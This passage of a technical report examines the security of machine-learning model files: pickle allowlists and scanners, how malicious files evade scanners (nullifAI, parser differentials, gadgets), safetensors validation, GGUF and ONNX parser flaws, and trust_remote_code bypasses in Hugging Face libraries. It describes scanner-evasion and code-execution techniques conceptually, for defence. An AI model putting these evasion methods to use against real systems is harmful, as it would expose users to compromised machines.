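Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. Earlier researchers had found 82 of the malicious models on Hugging Face, and the team made the other two to evade scanners. A harmless model counted as a success only if it loaded, performed a task and gave the same result as with ordinary pickle.

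PickleBall and PyTorch's restricted mode both blocked every malicious file, but PickleBall loaded 201 of the harmless models (79.8%), while the restricted mode loaded only 157 (62.3%). PickleBall's gains came from four libraries whose models the restricted mode could not load at all. For example, PickleBall loaded 17 of 18 Flair models. It did slightly worse than the restricted mode on one speech library, where two models opened a second pickle file while running.

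Of PickleBall's 51 failures, 44 came from two versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition software. Some YOLO files refer to a class by a shorter name than the one in the library's source code, so PickleBall did not recognise the class. A developer might be able to fix this without changing the basic method. Other failures look harder to eliminate. For example, some models contain extra information that a user attached after creating them, and nothing in the library's source code indicates that it will be there.

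PickleBall added little delay. It took a median of 14 seconds to analyse a library, which it has to do only when the library changes. Enforcement made loading the pickle instructions an average of 2.62% slower than with the version of pickle written in Python. The slowdown would be larger compared with the faster C version that programs normally use.

PickleBall also needed manual edits to the source code of five of the 16 libraries, roughly 10 to 100 lines in each, to work around limits in the analysis software. PyTorch's own code was too complicated to analyse fully, so the team manually supplemented that part of each policy with the existing `weights_only` list.

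#### Attacks that reuse permitted code

PickleBall's perfect score against malicious files is limited evidence of its security, because their writers were trying to fool users or scanners, not PickleBall. The files called functions for running commands or evaluating code, which no reasonable policy for loading a model would allow.

An attacker could still try to do harm with the functions that PickleBall permits. Kellas and colleagues acknowledged that PickleBall does not prevent a file from calling these functions in an unexpected order or with unexpected arguments. They compared this to return-to-libc attacks on older software, in which an attacker who cannot add new code to a program misuses the code already there. They knew of no such attack on PickleBall or on PyTorch's restricted mode, and left the possibility to future research.

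PickleBall's lists leave such an attacker a fair number of functions to misuse. For most of the libraries, the test models called only two functions, but the policy allowed 61. The import lists were looser still, with 767 to 1,816 entries for models that used 3 to 63. A tighter policy would give the attacker fewer options, but it would probably also reject more harmless models.

### Why scanners miss hostile files

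Scanners avoid most compatibility problems because users can ignore a warning and load the model anyway. Most scanners use a blocklist of functions known to be dangerous. Kellas and colleagues ran two scanners, ModelScan and ModelTracer, on the same 336 files. ModelScan reads a file's instructions without running them, whereas ModelTracer loads the file and monitors the resulting system calls.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught or blocked (of 84) | Harmless models flagged or blocked (of 252) |
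|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Blocklist, reads the file | 75 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Blocklist, runs the file | 44 | 0 |
| `weights_only` | Allowlist, one for all models | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Allowlist, one per library | 84 | 51 |

ModelTracer missed nearly half of the attacks because it flags only four kinds of system call, and opening a file is not one of them. A hostile model could therefore read secrets or overwrite files without being detected. This kind of scanner also has to run an attack to observe it, so it needs as much isolation as the loader it protects.

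ModelScan missed nine files. Five used dangerous functions that were not on its list. Three fetched a second set of instructions while loading, which a scanner that reads only the first set cannot detect. The ninth had more than one STOP instruction, and ModelScan stopped reading at the first. Python would have stopped there too, so that file could do harm only in combination with another file.

#### Functions missing from the list

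Python has only a few functions whose obvious purpose is to run arbitrary code, but many others call them indirectly. For example, a testing tool might run any command it receives, so a file can call that tool instead of the forbidden function. Security researchers call existing code that can be used this way a gadget.

*The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that finds gadgets automatically. The program traces how data moves through Python's libraries, uses a language model to identify functions an attacker could exploit, and then runs the results to check them. It found 133 gadgets. Almost all got past most of the four scanners tested, and 89% got past the best one.

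Liu and colleagues reported their findings so that the scanners' developers could add all 133 to their lists, but each new library or version may bring more. An attacker can also test a file privately against PickleScan, the open-source scanner that Hugging Face uses, and upload it only once it passes.

An allowlist would solve this problem for a scanner, but Liu and colleagues consider a general one impractical because every library needs different functions and keeps adding new ones. PickleScan uses both an allowlist and a denylist, and marks anything on neither as suspicious. The user then has to decide whether the file is safe, usually without the expertise to do so.

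#### Files that the scanner and the loader read differently

A complete blocklist would still fail if the scanner never reached the dangerous instruction. In January 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face that PickleScan had not marked as unsafe. It named the technique nullifAI. Each file began with instructions that opened a reverse shell, followed shortly by broken pickle data.

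PickleScan checked that a file was valid before it looked for dangerous functions, but Python runs each instruction as it reads it. In the example above, a meaningless instruction in place of step 6 would cause an error, but only after step 5 had printed "hello". ReversingLabs confirmed this with a harmless pickle file that wrote text to the disk. PickleScan warned about the intact version. When ReversingLabs inserted one faulty instruction just before the end, PickleScan reported an error and no dangerous functions, but loading the file still wrote the text.

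The two models on Hugging Face were also compressed with 7z instead of the usual ZIP, which ReversingLabs thought was the likelier reason PickleScan had missed them. `torch.load` could not open the 7z files by default, so a victim would have had to unpack them first. ReversingLabs suspected somebody was testing a method. Hugging Face removed both models within 24 hours of the report and changed PickleScan to handle broken files.

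Later that year JFrog found three more weaknesses. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) explains that PickleScan chose how to read a file from the ending of its name, while PyTorch looked at the contents, so a misleading name could make the scan fail. PickleScan also stopped scanning ZIP archives with an incorrect checksum, a number used to detect damaged data, whereas PyTorch ignored the checksum and loaded the model. Third, PickleScan compared full module names with its blocklist, so it gave only a milder warning about a dangerous function if the file reached it through a part of a forbidden module. PickleScan's developer fixed all three in version 0.0.31, about two months after JFrog reported them. Later flaws include one from 2026, listed in vuln.today's *CVE-2025-10157*, that let a file get blocked functions past every version before 1.0.4.

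Liu and colleagues looked for such mismatches systematically by tracing the public loading functions of five frameworks, including PyTorch, NumPy and Keras, to see which could end up opening pickle data. They found 22 routes, each with its own combination of archives, compression or encoding, and existing scanners missed 19 of them entirely. They also found nine ways to make a scanner stop with an error on a file that still loads, and seven of these worked against every scanner tested. The nullifAI files relied on the same kind of error.

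#### Three versions of pickle

Some disagreements come from Python itself. Pickle has no official specification, and Python includes three programs that interpret it. The original, written in Python, and a faster version, written in C, both load files. Python normally tries the C version first. The third program, `pickletools`, only lists a file's instructions. PickleScan and ModelScan both depend on `pickletools`, so they examine a file with a different program from the one the user opens it with.

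Applegate and Kellas wrote PickleFuzzer to find files that the three programs treat differently. It generates a random but valid sequence of instructions, normally up to 20 plus a final STOP, and gives the same sequence to all three. It then checks whether one reported an error that the others did not, or finished with different contents in its storage areas. Because PickleFuzzer compares the programs with one another, it does not need a specification.

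PickleFuzzer found 14 discrepancies, four of which an attacker could use to get a malicious file past scanners such as those on Hugging Face. The Python Software Foundation had released six fixes by the time Applegate and Kellas published their results. There may well be more discrepancies, because PickleFuzzer excludes malformed files by design, the kind that the nullifAI attacker used, and random testing cannot show that none remain.

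A scanner that used the same code as the loader would avoid many of these mismatches. But it would still need a list of dangerous functions, and it would have to keep up with every library that wraps pickle data in its own archive format.

### Scanning as a cheap filter

Scanning remains useful because most attackers do not go to this much trouble. ModelScan caught 75 of the 84 malicious files that Kellas and colleagues collected, nearly all of them from Hugging Face. That result may overstate how well scanners work in general, since researchers had used scanners to find those files, but the threats were real. The security company Rapid7 has analysed pickle models that installed VShell, a program that lets an intruder control a machine remotely. A scanner that only reads instructions can block known attacks like these with little computation, because it does not have to load the model or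 run any of its code.

Scanning an entire hub can also find malware that users have already downloaded. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. It found five malicious models, which users had downloaded 2,428 times. These used GGUF, a format for running language models on personal computers, so the result is weak evidence of how common pickle attacks are. The scan could count only malware it recognised.

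At that scale, false alarms become a serious problem. ModelScan flagged 16 of the 252 harmless models, or about 6.3%. If that rate held for a million harmless pickle models, about 63,000 would carry a warning, and users would soon learn to ignore the warnings. A shorter blocklist would cause fewer false alarms but miss more attacks.

JFrog, which sells its own scanner, defends blocklists by arguing that a strict allowlist slows developers down and tempts them to switch the protection off, as Flair's developers did with PyTorch's. It prefers a blocklist that a research team keeps up to date. JFrog calls scanning a first layer of security, and also tells organisations to use safer formats and to open models in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can access.

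JFrog also recommends that organisations remove any model whose scan fails for any reason. If PickleScan's users had followed this rule, they would have rejected the files with broken pickles, misleading names or bad checksums, because each of these bypasses worked by causing an error. The rule does not catch a gadget that is missing from the list, and it sometimes rejects a damaged but harmless file. A conversion service can accept these wrongful rejections more easily than a public hub can, since each one causes a single failed job and the uploader can save the model again.

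## Can a file format hold nothing but data?

Restricted loaders and scanners try to make pickle files safer to open, whereas the safetensors format contains no instructions to run. The program that loads a safetensors file is still exposed to attack, because it has to work out from untrusted bytes where each array begins and ends.

### The layout of a safetensors file

According to the Safetensors documentation, a file has three parts:

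1. The first eight bytes hold a whole number, the length of the header, with the least significant byte first.
2. The header comes next. It is JSON, a common text format for structured data, and gives each array's name, number type, shape and two offsets, which are the positions where the array's bytes begin and end.
3. The rest of the file consists of the arrays' raw bytes, one array after another.

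The offsets are relative to the start of the third part. The second offset is the position just after the array's last byte, so subtracting the first from it gives the array's length in bytes. The header may also include an entry named `__metadata__` that holds pairs of text, such as a label and its value.

Suppose a model has a single array, `w`, with two rows and three columns of 32-bit floating-point numbers. It contains six numbers of four bytes each, or 24 bytes, so its offsets are 0 and 24. The header is:

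`{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]}}`

This text has 57 characters. The official writer adds spaces until the length is a multiple of eight, which makes it 64. The whole file is then 96 bytes long:

| Bytes, counting from 0 | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | The number 64 |
| 8 to 64 | The header text |
| 65 to 71 | Seven spaces |
| 72 to 95 | The six numbers |

A second array of the same size would have offsets 24 and 48. The header gives every array's position, so a program can read one array from a very large file without reading the others.

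### What the reader has to check

The file's author chooses every number in the header, so the reader cannot rely on any of them. Safetensors' *tensor.rs*, the source code of the official reader, shows which checks version 0.7.0 makes before it returns an array.

| Check | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The header is no longer than 100 million bytes | A file can make the reader spend a lot of time and memory on parsing text |
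| The header fits inside the file | The reader looks for text beyond the end of the file |
| Each array begins exactly where the previous one ends | Overlapping arrays let a small file expand into a huge amount of data, and gaps can hide other content |
| The calculation of an array's size does not overflow | An enormous array appears to need very little space |
| That size matches the array's offsets | A program treats a small block of data as a large array |
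| The last array ends where the file ends | Data is missing, or somebody has attached a second file |

Overflow is the least obvious of these problems. The reader stores sizes as 64-bit integers, which can hold values up to 2^64 − 1. In unchecked arithmetic, a larger result wraps around and starts again from zero. An array with the shape [2^62, 4] has 2^64 elements, so its size would come out as zero. If its start and end offsets were both 0, the sizes would match, and an unchecked reader would accept an array of 18 quintillion numbers with no data behind it. The official reader uses checked multiplication, which returns an error when the result overflows.

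These checks take little computation because the reader needs only the header and the file's length. Their running time depends on the number of arrays, not their size.

The documentation requires the header to begin with an opening brace, but version 0.7.0 does not enforce this. The code for the check is commented out, with a note to add it in version 0.4.0. This reader therefore accepts a header that begins with a space, which a stricter one would reject. That is harmless in itself, but it means that one correct-looking program can accept a file that another rejects.

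### The 2023 audit

Several of the checks date from the March 2023 Trail of Bits audit. Apart from the unsafe conversion script, Dahlgren and colleagues reported nine problems, none of high severity. They rated the library's memory safety strong, but its arithmetic and handling of untrusted data weak.

#### Files valid in two formats

When safetensors was audited, its parser did not check that the last array ended where the file did, so anyone could append a second file. The auditors used this to make polyglots, files that are valid in more than one format. They combined safetensors with PDF, ZIP, TFRecords (a dataset format) and the format of Keras, a machine-learning library. Their PDF report was also a ZIP archive containing the four examples.

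An attacker could use a file that one program reads as a harmless safetensors model and another reads as a backdoored Keras model. If the first program were a scanner and the second a loader, the scanner would approve the file without checking the backdoored model that the loader would open.

Hugging Face changed the reader to refuse files with extra data at the end, but this does not rule out every polyglot. ZIP programs look for their index at the end of a file and usually tolerate unrelated data before it, so an attacker could still declare a ZIP archive as the last array. The archive would pass all the checks in the table because safetensors allows any bytes in an array. A pipeline can avoid the confusion by deciding each file's format once and making every later program use that format.

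#### One header, two meanings

The second problem was a parser differential, in which two programs read the same file differently. The JSON standard does not specify how to handle two entries with the same name. The auditors found that the official reader rejected a header with duplicate names, Python's built-in JSON parser kept the last entry, and a popular Go parser kept the first. The same model file could therefore load with different weights in Python and Go programs.

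Hugging Face resolved this finding by improving the documentation. Before the audit, the Safetensors description did not specify the order of the eight length bytes, which later versions do. But clearer documentation does not change parsers that others have already written. The auditors had recommended replacing JSON with a custom binary header, specified precisely enough that software could generate matching parsers in any language. They also wanted each file to begin with a signature and a version number. The current format still uses a JSON header and has no signature or version number.

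#### Crashes

Malformed files could also make the reader panic, which is Rust's controlled way of stopping a program. A file with an overflowing size could pass the old checks and cause a panic when a program tried to use the array. The attacker gains no control this way, but can end a worker's job and perhaps the worker process.

By late April 2023, Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten findings. The remaining one concerned arrays with no elements. Hugging Face banned them, found that PyTorch and other libraries produce them in ordinary models, and allowed them again.

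No later public audit of similar scope appears to exist, although far more now depends on safetensors. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes it as the default format for distributing models on the Hub. The foundation took over the project in April 2026, and the project's maintainers are working with PyTorch's developers so that PyTorch itself may use safetensors to save models.

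### Memory errors in GGUF readers

GGUF, a format for running language models on personal computers, also has no instruction for calling a function. Its best-known reader is part of llama.cpp, which is written in C++. C++ does not normally check whether a program writes outside the memory it has reserved, so a wrong size in a file can do much more harm than it would in Rust.

The llama.cpp reader added up the sizes of all the arrays in a file to calculate how much memory they needed. According to the advisory *GHSA-vgg9-87g3-85w8*, this total could overflow, and the reader would then reserve too small a block and read or write past its end. The flaw, CVE-2025-53630, affected builds from b5001 until b5854 fixed it in July 2025, according to Mend's database entry *CVE-2025-53630* (2025).

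The fix missed part of the same source file. NVD's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) describes a second overflow there, which allowed at least 528 bytes of a model file's content to be written past the end of a memory block. Such a write can overwrite values that determine what the program runs next, so a file with no instructions may still cause code to run. Build b8146 fixed this overflow. GCVE's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) describes another miscalculation, in a different function, that could make the program reserve 4 MB for an array that needed exabytes. Build b7824 fixed it.

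The security group Talos had reported a similar overflow in the GGUF reader in 2024, and a *Security Advisory* (2026) listed further flaws in the C++ and Python readers in May 2026. The mistake recurs because the reader does arithmetic on the file's numbers in many places, and each place needs its own check.

There is some evidence that the code has improved. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) reports a test with a fuzzer, a program that makes many small changes to valid files and watches for crashes. The fuzzer ran the GGUF parser more than 12 million times in 24 hours without detecting a memory error, and a set of deliberately malformed files also revealed none. This suggests that the errors that are easy to find are gone. It is weaker evidence that the parser is free of overflows, which may require a few exact, very large numbers that random changes seldom produce.

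### Paths that lead outside the model in ONNX

ONNX is a format that stores a network's sequence of calculations along with its weights. A large model can keep its weights in separate files, and the ONNX file then contains a path to each one. The program that loads the model has to check that those paths stay inside the model's folder.

An ONNX model can store its arrays in separate files and refer to them by path. Versions of the onnx package before 1.13.0 did not restrict these paths to the model's folder, according to OSV's *CVE-2022-25882* (2023). A path could use `..`, which means "the folder above", to reach any file that the program had permission to read. The developers responded by removing dots and slashes from the start of each path. HiddenLayer's *Path sanitization bypass leading to arbitrary read* (2024) explains that this failed because a path could begin with the name of a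 real subfolder and then climb upwards. In HiddenLayer's demonstration, a password from a file outside the model's folder was loaded into one of the model's arrays.

HiddenLayer listed ONNX versions 1.4.0 to 1.15.0 as affected by the directory traversal flaw CVE-2024-27318. Version 1.16.0 fixed it, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *Onnx Directory Traversal vulnerability* (2024).

This attack runs no foreign code, and a user who loaded such a model on a laptop might lose nothing, since the password would stay there. A conversion service is more exposed because it would copy the password into the converted model and send that model to the person who uploaded the original. HDF5, a format for scientific data, can also refer to outside files, and the July 2026 intruder at Hugging Face used this feature.

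Later ONNX versions rejected any path containing `..` but did not check for symbolic links, small files that redirect a program to another location. A link inside the model's folder was therefore accepted even if its target was elsewhere. GitLab's *CVE-2026-34447* (2026) lists all ONNX versions before 1.21.0 as affected. ONNX Runtime, a separate program for running these models, needed its own fix for unsafe paths in version 1.24.1, according to Safety's *PyPI*. Writing files was also vulnerable in ONNX 1.17.0, where a crafted path could make the function that saves external data overwrite files elsewhere on the machine, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-51480* (2025).

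Each of the first two repairs targeted the most recently reported attack. A safetensors header has no field for a path, so the code that reads it has no path to check.

### Pickle inside Arrow and Parquet files

Apache Arrow is a widely used in-memory format for tables. Its Python library, PyArrow, also reads Parquet, the format to which the Hub's workers convert datasets. A table is plain data, but some programs need column types that Arrow lacks, such as images. Arrow lets them define extension types. The file stores an extension type's parameters as a block of metadata, which the reader passes to a function that rebuilds the type.

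PyArrow used the ordinary pickle loader to load one kind of extension type. Someone could therefore put a pickle program in a Parquet file's metadata, and PyArrow would run it when opening the file. In a harmless example from PyPI's *pyarrow_hotfix*, a column's description contains pickle instructions to print "hello world!". Pitrou (2023), in *CVE-2023-47248*, listed versions 0.14.0 to 14.0.0 as vulnerable and recommended 14.0.1. PyArrow now disables this kind of type by default.

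Banning pickle files would not have protected an operator, because the file really was in Parquet format. A scanner would have had to check the metadata, too.

The problem returned through Ray, the framework targeted in the ShadowRay attacks, which adds its own extension types to PyArrow when a program uses its data tools. Ray's developers removed an unsafe design in May 2024, but in July 2025 they added a call to cloudpickle, a relative of pickle, to the replacement. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-41486* (2026), a Parquet file could then run code before Ray had read any rows. The flaw affected versions from 2.49.0 until the fix in 2.55.0. That fix did not cover Ray's reader for WebDataset, another dataset format, which GitLab noted in a separate advisory had the same weakness. The flaw came from a function that Ray had registered with PyArrow, which was up to date.

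The Java module parquet-avro, which reads a description of the table from a Parquet file's metadata, had a comparable flaw. *CVE-2025-30065* (Wu, 2025) reports that versions up to 1.15.0 could run an attacker's code while reading that description. Version 1.15.1 limited the module to trusted packages of Java code, but the default list still included packages that an attacker could use. Version 1.15.2 fixed this remaining flaw, which Apache says affected only applications using two of the module's three ways of representing data.

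Arrow's maintainers had discussed the risks of untrusted files informally for years before they published a policy, according to Apache Arrow's *Introducing a Security Model for Arrow* (2026). The policy, *Security Considerations*, tells developers not to use pickle for the metadata of extension types and strongly recommends that applications validate any table from an untrusted source.

Arrow's C++ readers do not validate data automatically, because validation can be slow and is unnecessary for trusted files. A column of text in Arrow has an offset for each value, so a table with a billion rows has about a billion offsets to check. If a program skips the check, a false offset can make it read memory outside the table. Safetensors can check everything quickly because it supports only arrays of fixed-size numbers, which don't need an offset for each value.

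### Memory-safe languages and verified parsers

The safetensors and GGUF readers had almost the same bug, an unchecked calculation of an array's size. It caused a panic in the safetensors reader, which is written in Rust, and memory corruption in the GGUF reader, which is written in C++. Rust inserts checks that stop a program from reading or writing outside an object's memory, so a memory-safe language turns many possible takeovers into crashes. Because those crashes can still happen, a service that opens strangers' files needs to restart failed workers and limit how often a bad job can run.

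Some Rust code bypasses these checks for speed or to communicate with the operating system. Rust's standard library contains such code, so Rust programs depend on it even if their authors write none. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* describes a project to prove that the library's code is free of such errors. The project has been open to any volunteer since November 2024.

Memory safety does not prevent the other two mechanisms, because in both the code does what it was written to do. The ONNX function that followed a bad path and the PyArrow function that loaded a pickle were both written in Python, and parquet-avro is a Java library.

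Formal verification covers every possible input, whereas a fuzzer can try only some. Engineers state a property, such as "the reader never accepts overlapping arrays", and produce a mathematical proof that the code has it, and a computer checks the proof. This used to take many person-years even for well-defined programs such as a compiler, although AI systems now write some of the proofs. Safetensors would be a good candidate because its rules for offsets and sizes take up only a few dozen lines of code.

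A proof covers only the properties that the engineers stated, and it assumes that the software underneath works. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib, written in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. The fuzzer found two bugs. One allowed denial of service and was in a part of the program whose correct behaviour nobody had specified. The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every Lean program.

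The proved code had no errors, so the proofs worked as intended. Lean (2026) fixed the runtime in version 4.29.1. According to the release note, the cause was an integer overflow, a common kind of bug, in the calculation of how much memory to reserve.

A formally verified ONNX reader could still leak a password if its specification allowed a model file to refer to any path. Engineers would first have to decide what a model file should be able to refer to, because proof software can only check the reader against its specification.

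### What a strict format leaves out

Safetensors is easier to secure than Arrow or ONNX largely because it can express less. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) notes that the format cannot save a model's architecture or callbacks (functions that run at set points during training), which may deter some developers.

Even some models that contain only numbers take extra work to save in safetensors. Many language models use the same array to read words in and to choose which words to produce. In a pickle file, two names can refer to that array. Safetensors does not allow two names to refer to the same data, so the saving program has to store the array twice, or store it once and rely on the loading program to restore the second name.

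Training checkpoints are harder to store as pure data than weights alone. Adam, a common training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every weight, and these would fit in safetensors as ordinary arrays. But a checkpoint also records the step number, the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generator and sometimes a library's own Python objects, often nested inside one another. Safetensors stores only a flat list of arrays and some pairs of text. Developers can name the arrays systematically and put the remaining values in a JSON file, but they have to design that arrangement and keep it compatible between versions. Pickle saves the whole structure with one function call, which helps explain why a team may publish its weights as safetensors but still resume its own training runs from pickle.

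A data-only file cannot hold an unusual architecture, because an architecture consists of calculations. A model with such an architecture still needs its developer's remote code, however strict the format of its weights.

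## Why have settings that forbid a model's own code failed?

Developers ship remote code with a model when the loading library lacks some part of the model's network. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a new method for representing each word's position in a sentence in a language model. Without the developer's code, every user would have to write that part themselves.

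Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74% of the 2.1 million they examined. Almost two thirds of these repositories were for generating text, including that of DeepSeek-R1, a well-known language model released in January 2025. The team selected repositories partly by file name, so some of the models may load without the custom code.

Most of this code is probably harmless. The team searched it for malware signatures and found mainly file formats and checks for virtual machines. ClamAV, PickleScan and ModelScan found nothing in the code that runs during loading, but that is weak evidence because they mainly examine stored model files, not Python source code.

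### What trust_remote_code promises

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, also has the `trust_remote_code` setting found in Transformers. When the setting is off, the library should use only its own code and stop with an error if a model needs other code. Turning it on lets the repository's code run without restriction, and there is no intermediate option. None of the five model-sharing platforms that Siddiq and colleagues studied fully sandboxes custom code while a model loads.

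A library typically loads a model in this order:

1. It downloads the configuration file.
2. It looks for signs that the model needs Python files from the repository.
3. If it finds any and the setting is off, it stops.
4. It downloads the remaining files.
5. It imports the code, builds the network and fills in the weights.

Importing a Python file runs it, so the danger comes in step 5. A check in step 3 has to predict everything that step 5 will import. If it misses a file, that file's code runs even with the setting off.

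### A configuration field that fetched code from another repository

In March 2025, Transformers gained a feature called Hub Kernels. A kernel here is a small package of fast code for one calculation, such as attention, which a language model uses to relate words to each other. Developers publish kernels on the Hub as Python packages, and Transformers downloads and imports one when it receives a name in the form "owner/repository".

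A model's author could name the kernel repository that Transformers loaded, according to Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection*. Transformers copied every field in a model's `config.json` into its own configuration object, including fields meant only for internal use. One internal field selected the attention code. If `config.json` set this field to the name of a kernel repository, Transformers fetched that repository and ran its code without checking `trust_remote_code`. A user who inspected the model's own repository would have found no Python code.

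The developers had seen part of the danger. Transformers removed the internal field when it saved a configuration and replaced the public version of that field when it read one. But it did not remove the internal field when reading, even though the configuration may come from an untrusted source.

The flaw, CVE-2026-4372, affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x on machines that had the optional `kernels` package. NVD's *CVE-2026-4372* lists all versions before 5.3.0 as affected, but Pluto Security traced the vulnerable code to a change in 4.56.0.

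Pluto Security estimated about 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions in the 27 weeks before the fix. Far fewer machines were at risk, because automated systems download the same library repeatedly and the `kernels` package had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. Pluto Security argues that the machines with this package matter most, because they tend to be GPU servers with access to cloud credentials and training data. This is plausible, though download counts cannot confirm it. The company reported no attacks that used the flaw.

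Hugging Face released a fix in Transformers 5.3.0 on 4 March 2026, within ten days of the report. The library now ignores two internal fields when it reads a configuration file, and refuses any kernel from outside Hugging Face's official collection unless `trust_remote_code` is on.

The list of ignored fields will fail if a developer adds another dangerous field without listing it. Pluto Security would have preferred a list of permitted fields. The restriction on kernels is more reliable because it applies no matter how the kernel's name reached the loader.

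Many users had little reason to upgrade quickly. The release notes mentioned a security problem in one line about kernels, without saying how serious it was. The public vulnerability record appeared 81 days later. Almost three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

### A check on one download and code from the next

Diffusers checked for custom code before importing it, but the copy of the configuration file it checked was not the copy it later used. Zaban and Shani (2026) explain in *FaceHugger*, a report for the security company Zafran, that the library made two separate requests to the Hub. It first downloaded only the configuration file and checked it for custom code. It then downloaded the rest of the repository, read the configuration again from the new copy, and imported any custom code that this copy specified.

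Unless the user had specified a commit, each request fetched whatever version was newest at that moment. The repository's author could therefore change the files between the two requests:

| Time | What Diffusers does | What the repository contains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Downloads the configuration, finds no custom code and lets the load continue | A harmless model |
| Between the requests | Prepares the next download | The author adds custom code and a configuration that refers to it |
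| About 0.3 seconds | Downloads the rest of the repository | The altered model |
| Shortly afterwards | Reads the new configuration and imports the custom code | The author restores the harmless model |

This is a time-of-check to time-of-use race, in which a program checks something and later uses it without checking whether it has changed. In Zaban and Shani's tests, the author had about 0.3 seconds to make the change. The attack also worked only on users who did not already have the files, because Diffusers skipped the second request if everything was in its local cache.

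An attacker could not reliably hit one chosen victim in so short a time, but the owner of a popular repository could switch the files back and forth until some downloads coincided with the gap. At one new download per second, each switch would affect about 0.3 downloads on average. Users who began a download while the altered version was in place would get the normal error about custom code, so frequent switching might attract attention.

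#### Flaws that needed no timing

Only this Diffusers flaw, CVE-2026-45804, depended on files changing at the right moment, although Zaban and Shani describe all of the Diffusers flaws as races. The others arose because the check and the loader handled unchanged files differently.

The simplest flaw, CVE-2026-44827, came from how Diffusers built a file name. A user can request a custom pipeline, the code that connects a model's parts, by name. If the user gives no name, Python stores the value `None`. The loader added ".py" to this value and imported `None.py` if the repository had such a file. The check for custom code did not build the name this way, so it missed the file. An attacker could also make `None.py` return a normal pipeline so that the model worked as expected.

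A GitHub user called Vancir reported three more variants, which share the number CVE-2026-44513. In one, someone loaded a model from one repository and a pipeline from another, but the check searched only the model's repository. The other two involved models already on disk. The check was inside Diffusers' download function, which Diffusers did not call for these models. OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) confirms that code could run even if a user had explicitly set `trust_remote_code=False`.

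#### Moving the check to the import

Hugging Face fixed all of these flaws in Diffusers 0.38.0, about six weeks after Zaban and Shani reported theirs. According to GCVE's *PYSEC-2026-41*, the developers moved the check from the download function to the function that fetches every custom Python module, whether from the Hub or a local folder.

The new check runs when Diffusers is about to load a particular Python file, and blocks the file if the setting is off. It therefore does not have to predict whether a model will need custom code. The file's name, source repository and arrival time make no difference, so an attacker cannot bypass the check by changing the repository between downloads. This works as long as every import of outside code goes through the same function. In Transformers, the kernel loader had added a way to import outside code without a check.

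The Hacker News reported that the maintainers advised users who could not upgrade to load only from audited, fully trusted sources and to search local copies for unexpected Python files, precautions the setting was supposed to make unnecessary.

Moving the check does not help users who turn the setting on, because they may read one version of the code and then run another. Zaban and Shani found that some Transformers functions could fetch newer code than the version they had started to load. When Transformers downloads new code, it prints a warning with a recommendation to specify an exact version, but it still runs the code.

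### Code saved to disk before the user agrees

A less serious flaw in Transformers saved a model's code to disk without running it. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), a notice from a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, covers versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1. Some repositories include their own code for generating text. Transformers downloaded this code into its module cache before asking the user for permission to run it. If the user refused, the code did not run but stayed on the disk.

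The attacker would still need a program to import the saved Python file, which does nothing until then. CERT/CC warns that this could happen where several loads share a cache, since Transformers might later use the file while loading a model that the user trusts. It does not describe a demonstration of such an attack. The risk is greatest for a worker that keeps its cache between jobs from different people, and an operator can reduce it by deleting the cache after each job.

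CERT/CC told Hugging Face about the flaw on 4 August 2026. When it published the notice on 1 September, it had received no statement from the company and knew of no patch.

### Configuration files that name functions

An attacker may not need to supply any Python code. Transformers normally reads a short label such as "llama" from the configuration file and finds the matching class in a fixed table. If the label isn't in the table, nothing happens. Some other libraries let the configuration file give the full name of a Python class, then import and call whatever has that name. An attacker's file can therefore name a function that runs commands and supply its arguments. A pickle file can do the same with its GLOBAL and REDUCE instructions, but here the instructions are in a JSON or YAML text file.

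#### Hydra

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found this weakness in three libraries in 2025 and published the details in January 2026. The libraries were NVIDIA's NeMo, Salesforce's Uni2TS, and FlexTok, which researchers at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL created. All three passed a model's settings to Hydra, a configuration tool maintained by Meta. The libraries' developers used Hydra's `instantiate` function to create objects from their own classes, but `instantiate` accepts the name of any function.

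Uni2TS and FlexTok stored weights only as safetensors. This did not protect them, because Uni2TS took the name of the function to call from a `config.json` file next to the weights, and FlexTok could also take it from the `__metadata__` entry in the safetensors header. A safetensors file with a function name in that entry would still be valid, so the official reader would correctly accept it.

All three teams have fixed their libraries, and Unit 42 had found no attacks by December 2025. The flaw in NeMo had apparently existed since at least 2020, and more than 700 models on Hugging Face used NeMo's format.

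Hydra's developers responded with a warning and a list of forbidden names. An attacker can easily get around such a list because the same Python function often has several names. If one module imports another, a program can reach the second module's functions through the first. Hydra's documentation says the list is incomplete and that programmers should not rely on it alone.

NeMo's developers chose a stronger check. NeMo first requires the name to begin with an approved package name. It then finds the object the name refers to and checks which module the object really belongs to and whether it is the expected kind of class. A function from outside NeMo fails this test even if the attacker reaches it through a NeMo module.

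Other libraries may have the same problem. Unit 42 counted more than 100 Python libraries that models on Hugging Face use, almost 50 of which use Hydra in some way, though not necessarily on untrusted settings. In April 2026, Cherny reported another flaw in NeMo that let an imported model run code without a warning.

#### Keras safe mode

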